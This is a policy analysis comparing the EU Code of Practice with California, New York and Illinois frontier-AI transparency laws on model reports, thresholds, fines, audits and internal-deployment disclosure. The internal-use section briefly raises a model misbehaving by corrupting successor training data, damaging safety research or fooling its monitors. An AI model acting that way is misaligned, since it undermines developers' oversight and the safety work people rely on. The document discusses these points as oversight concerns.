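The three state laws are California's SB 53, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, reproduces SB 53 as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The European rules come from the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), part of a code of practice that companies can sign to show they comply with the AI Act.

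| | EU Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, audits from 2028 |
| Who is covered | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Same as California | Same as California |
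| When the report is due | Before the model enters the EU market | By release of a new or substantially modified model | Same | Same |
| Risk assessment | How the company identified, analysed and reduced the risks | Summary of assessments and results (large developers) | Same | Same, in machine-readable form |
| Outside evaluators | Their reports, or a reason for not using any | The extent of their involvement (large developers) | Same | Same, plus a yearly audit |
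| Who may read it | The AI Office, and in some cases the public in summary | Anyone | Anyone | Anyone |
| What the public version may leave out | Commercially sensitive material and details that would weaken safeguards | Trade secrets and details that would harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or whose release would break a law | Same | Same |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |

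The state laws share most of their wording. They require every developer of a covered model to publish a report with seven basic facts, such as the release date, languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The laws define this as a foreseeable risk that certain kinds of incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A system card counts as the report if it includes the required information, so a company that already publishes detailed cards has little to add.

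A start-up with less revenue could release an equally powerful model and list its languages and intended uses without mentioning weapons. It might not be fined even for omitting the languages and uses, because all three acts penalize only large developers for failing to publish. California's legislators spared smaller companies but acknowledged that those companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future.

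The fines are also small for a large company. For a business with $20 billion in annual revenue, California's maximum of $1 million is 0.005% of revenue, while a fine of 3% would be $600 million. A developer that wanted to release a model before its report was ready might decide to pay $1 million to avoid the delay. It would probably worry more about bad publicity and the ban in all three laws on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

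The European fines are for breaking the AI Act, since the Code is voluntary. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains that regulators will presume a company following the Code complies with the Act, which gives companies a strong incentive to sign. The Code's drafters expected this chapter to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

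### Redactions, omissions and audits

Under the state laws, a company that redacts its report must describe the nature of the redactions and the reasons for them, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. The rule is sensible, but the documents it covers only have to contain summaries, so a company can leave out an awkward result without redacting or justifying anything. METR ran into a similar problem with Anthropic's risk report.

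California and New York don't require anyone outside the company to compare the redacted report with the original. Illinois will from 2028, when large developers must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor gets unredacted versions of everything the company published under the act, but the company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no notes. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

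Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The act doesn't define "financial interest", so it isn't clear whether the rule would exclude a firm like Accenture, which is already an embedded evaluator at Anthropic and has other business with it.

The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as a move from self-reporting to independent verification. The audit does verify compliance, but it won't necessarily verify claims about risk. The auditor has to decide whether the company substantially followed the act and its own safety framework, which explains how it manages catastrophic risk. If that framework calls for one weak biology test, the company could pass by running that test and summarising the result.

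Under *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill proposed in the U.S. House of Representatives, licensed outside bodies would assess whether the largest developers' frameworks and controls are adequate to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. An auditor who can fail a company for having a bad framework is much more useful to the public than one who only checks that the company followed it. But researchers haven't agreed on how to measure some of these risks, so two qualified auditors could reach different conclusions.

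### Would the rules have covered the 2025 releases?

None of these rules was in force in spring 2025. If they had been, the state laws would have required Google to publish its report by 25 March, provided it had used more than 10²⁶ operations to train Gemini 2.5 Pro. The state laws make no exception for experimental versions. They exempt a model that a company shares primarily for development or evaluation, but Google could hardly have claimed that exemption for a model it was offering to paying subscribers.

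OpenAI's explanation for GPT-4.1 wouldn't have worked on its own, because the laws define a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, not by how it compares with the company's best model. However, GPT-4.1 may have been below the threshold. One outside guess gave the original GPT-4 about 1.1 trillion parameters and 2 trillion tokens of training text. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token:

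6 × (1.1 × 10¹²) × (2 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁵

That is about an eighth of the state threshold but slightly above the European one. If GPT-4.1 needed a similar amount, the state laws wouldn't have required OpenAI to publish anything about it. Under the EU Code, OpenAI would have had to send the AI Office a report, but it might not have had to publish even a summary, because the European Commission asks signatories to do so only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

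The threshold also leaves out some models for which readers particularly need a report, such as the larger gpt-oss model, an open-weight model whose training data OpenAI filtered for hazardous biology. OpenAI used 2.1 million GPU-hours to train it. Even if each chip had constantly run at about 10¹⁵ operations a second, close to its theoretical peak for a common training format, the total would be about 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth of the state threshold. OpenAI published the gpt-oss card voluntarily, and the state laws wouldn't require it to publish one for a similar model today.

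Outsiders usually can't make even this rough calculation, because developers of closed models rarely disclose their computing power. A missing report could mean that a company has broken the law or that its model is too small to need one. California's law requires the state's technology department to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions, taking into account whether outsiders can verify who is covered. In the meantime, a developer could state whether each new model is above the threshold.

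### Same law, different tests

A large developer in any of the three states has to summarise the assessments it conducted under its own framework. Suppose one company reports that its model scored 62% on a 1,000-question virology test, and another reports that six biologists tried its model and didn't think it would help a novice. Both reports could satisfy the law, but a reader couldn't tell which model was more dangerous. Illinois's requirement that summaries be machine-readable would help a researcher find the two results but not compare them.

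Much therefore depends on what companies promise in their frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would have scored 54%, so the difficulty of the subject doesn't fully explain the low scores.

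Stelling and colleagues found that many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, including whether to pause development. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. These scores measure only written commitments, so a company with a poor framework could still run excellent tests.

Companies have more reason to word their frameworks vaguely once they can be fined for breaking them. A company that promises to test every new model with 500 questions on pathogens can be caught if it uses 300, but it is almost impossible to show that a company broke a promise of "appropriate testing". The ban on misleading statements also encourages vagueness, because "the model can't help with any of ten listed pathogens" is much easier to disprove than "we consider the risk acceptable".

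The state laws address one of the study's complaints, that companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. A large developer that makes a material change to its framework must now publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. New York also requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject, while California requires only a description of how the company "approaches" it. New York's wording gives the state a better argument against an empty framework, but courts would still have to decide how much detail is enough.

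The EU Code goes further on methods. The European Commission writes that signatories will often have to adopt "at least the state of the art". They must give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so its staff can see what the test was like. They also need independent evaluators unless their model is about as safe as one already assessed or they can't find anyone qualified. But the Code doesn't prescribe a benchmark, an elicitation budget or a scoring rule, so the AI Office may be unable to rank companies' results, even though it will understand each company's results much better than the public will.

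### Models in use before release

All four sets of rules tie the model report to release, but companies often use a model internally for weeks or months first. Staff may use it to write software, create training data or test other models. If it misbehaves, it could damage safety research or corrupt its successor's training data before the public knows the model exists. Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer that companies should disclose new capabilities closer to when they notice them, so that society has more time to prepare.

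The states handle internal use with confidential reports. California requires large developers to send its emergency services office a summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. A developer can choose another reasonable schedule by informing the office, whereas in New York the regulator has to agree to the change. California, New York and Illinois exempt these summaries from public-records requests. If a company starts using a model internally in January and releases it in June, the regulator will probably receive one or two summaries in that time, and the public will receive nothing until June. The company does not have to publish a report on a model it never releases.

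The laws also don't list what a summary must contain. As the duty covers "any assessment", a company that has assessed very little has very little to send. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, find the same gap in the EU Code, which requires the model report to describe how a company has used the model but doesn't specify the details. They propose four categories:

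| Category | Examples of what to disclose |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on a few public tests relevant to automating AI research |
| Use | How long the model works without human guidance, and what share of changes to the training software a human expert reviews |
| Safeguards | Whether staff have tried to make the model fool its monitors |
| Governance | Prohibited uses, and roughly how many employees have access |

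They want new test scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. They also include publicly available models if the company relies on them for sensitive work, such as training other models. This is sensible, because public access to a model doesn't remove the risks of using it inside the company.

Developers have some good reasons to object. Competitors who learn of a sudden shift of computing power to internal work could infer that a new model is coming and speed up their own work. Charnock and colleagues would therefore have developers publish only general summaries and give the details to regulators or trusted outside bodies. They admit that a company could still hurt its reputation by disclosing that a model works for days with little supervision. But the public most needs this kind of fact, so embarrassment is a poor reason to keep it secret.

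Early disclosure is possible. Anthropic published detailed test results for Mythos Preview, which showed a large improvement in hacking ability, without releasing the model to the general public. It also disclosed that its staff had used the model widely during the later stages of development.

### The unpublished federal framework

The US government has a voluntary programme for testing frontier models but has reportedly decided not to publish the rules. In Homeland Security Newswire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites a 4 August 2026 Axios report that the public won't learn which companies are covered, what criteria the evaluators use, or which "trusted partners" get early access to models.

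Londoño accepts that some details should stay classified because they could help someone carry out a cyberattack, but he argues that this doesn't justify hiding the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging one. If the definition and criteria are secret, a favourable result doesn't really reassure people who worry about AI risks, and a company that receives an unfavourable one may suspect political motives. The secrecy could also hide favouritism, though he gives no evidence that it has.

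His argument is convincing for the general criteria. A government can keep its test questions secret and still publish the subjects it tests, the level of performance that would worry it, and what happens when a model reaches that level. If a model report says only that the model went through federal testing, readers won't know whether the evaluators spent an afternoon or a month on it, or whether a model could fail. The state laws don't solve this problem, because a summary of "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved" could be just as brief.

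### Flexible rules or fixed contents

The best argument for flexible rules is that good tests quickly go out of date, as OpenAI's older set of forbidden requests did. A law that named a benchmark in 2023 might now require companies to run a test that every new model passes. Companies might also prepare their models for the official test and neglect other risks.

Political caution is another reason. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on frontier model safety. An analysis by the California State Assembly (2025) describes SB 53 as much narrower and "very light-touch", with transparency as its main tool. The narrower approach has been easier to pass, and New York and Illinois have since copied much of it. The Illinois House approved SB 315 by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). A law with detailed testing rules would probably have met more resistance.

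People who want the law to specify what reports must contain can cite SB 53's own findings, which call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". The reports are now mandatory for large developers, but the law does little to standardise them. It encourages companies to match or exceed the industry's best practices but does not require it. A less careful company can therefore comply by publishing two reassuring paragraphs, even if a more careful competitor discloses unflattering results in detail.

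If a law fixes what a report must contain, a company may treat that minimum as all it ever needs to disclose. It can also fill in a compulsory form with very vague answers, as the EU's training-data summaries show. Regulators would have to check the answers and reject empty ones, which takes staff and expertise.

Even so, a law can require developers to report certain facts about a test without choosing the test. Every benchmark has a specific number of questions, and every result comes from a particular version of a model with its safeguards on or off. A 2023 law requiring these facts would not be obsolete today. The case for flexibility is much stronger for the choice of benchmark, the elicitation method and the threshold for concern, where researchers are still learning what works.

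The New York State Senate text lets the office that administers the RAISE Act consider additional reporting or publication requirements without a new law. Its examples include information shared after a safety incident and the submission of frameworks to the office. The list doesn't include details of test methods, but it is explicitly not exhaustive, so the office could probably require those details if it decided that they would improve safety and transparency.
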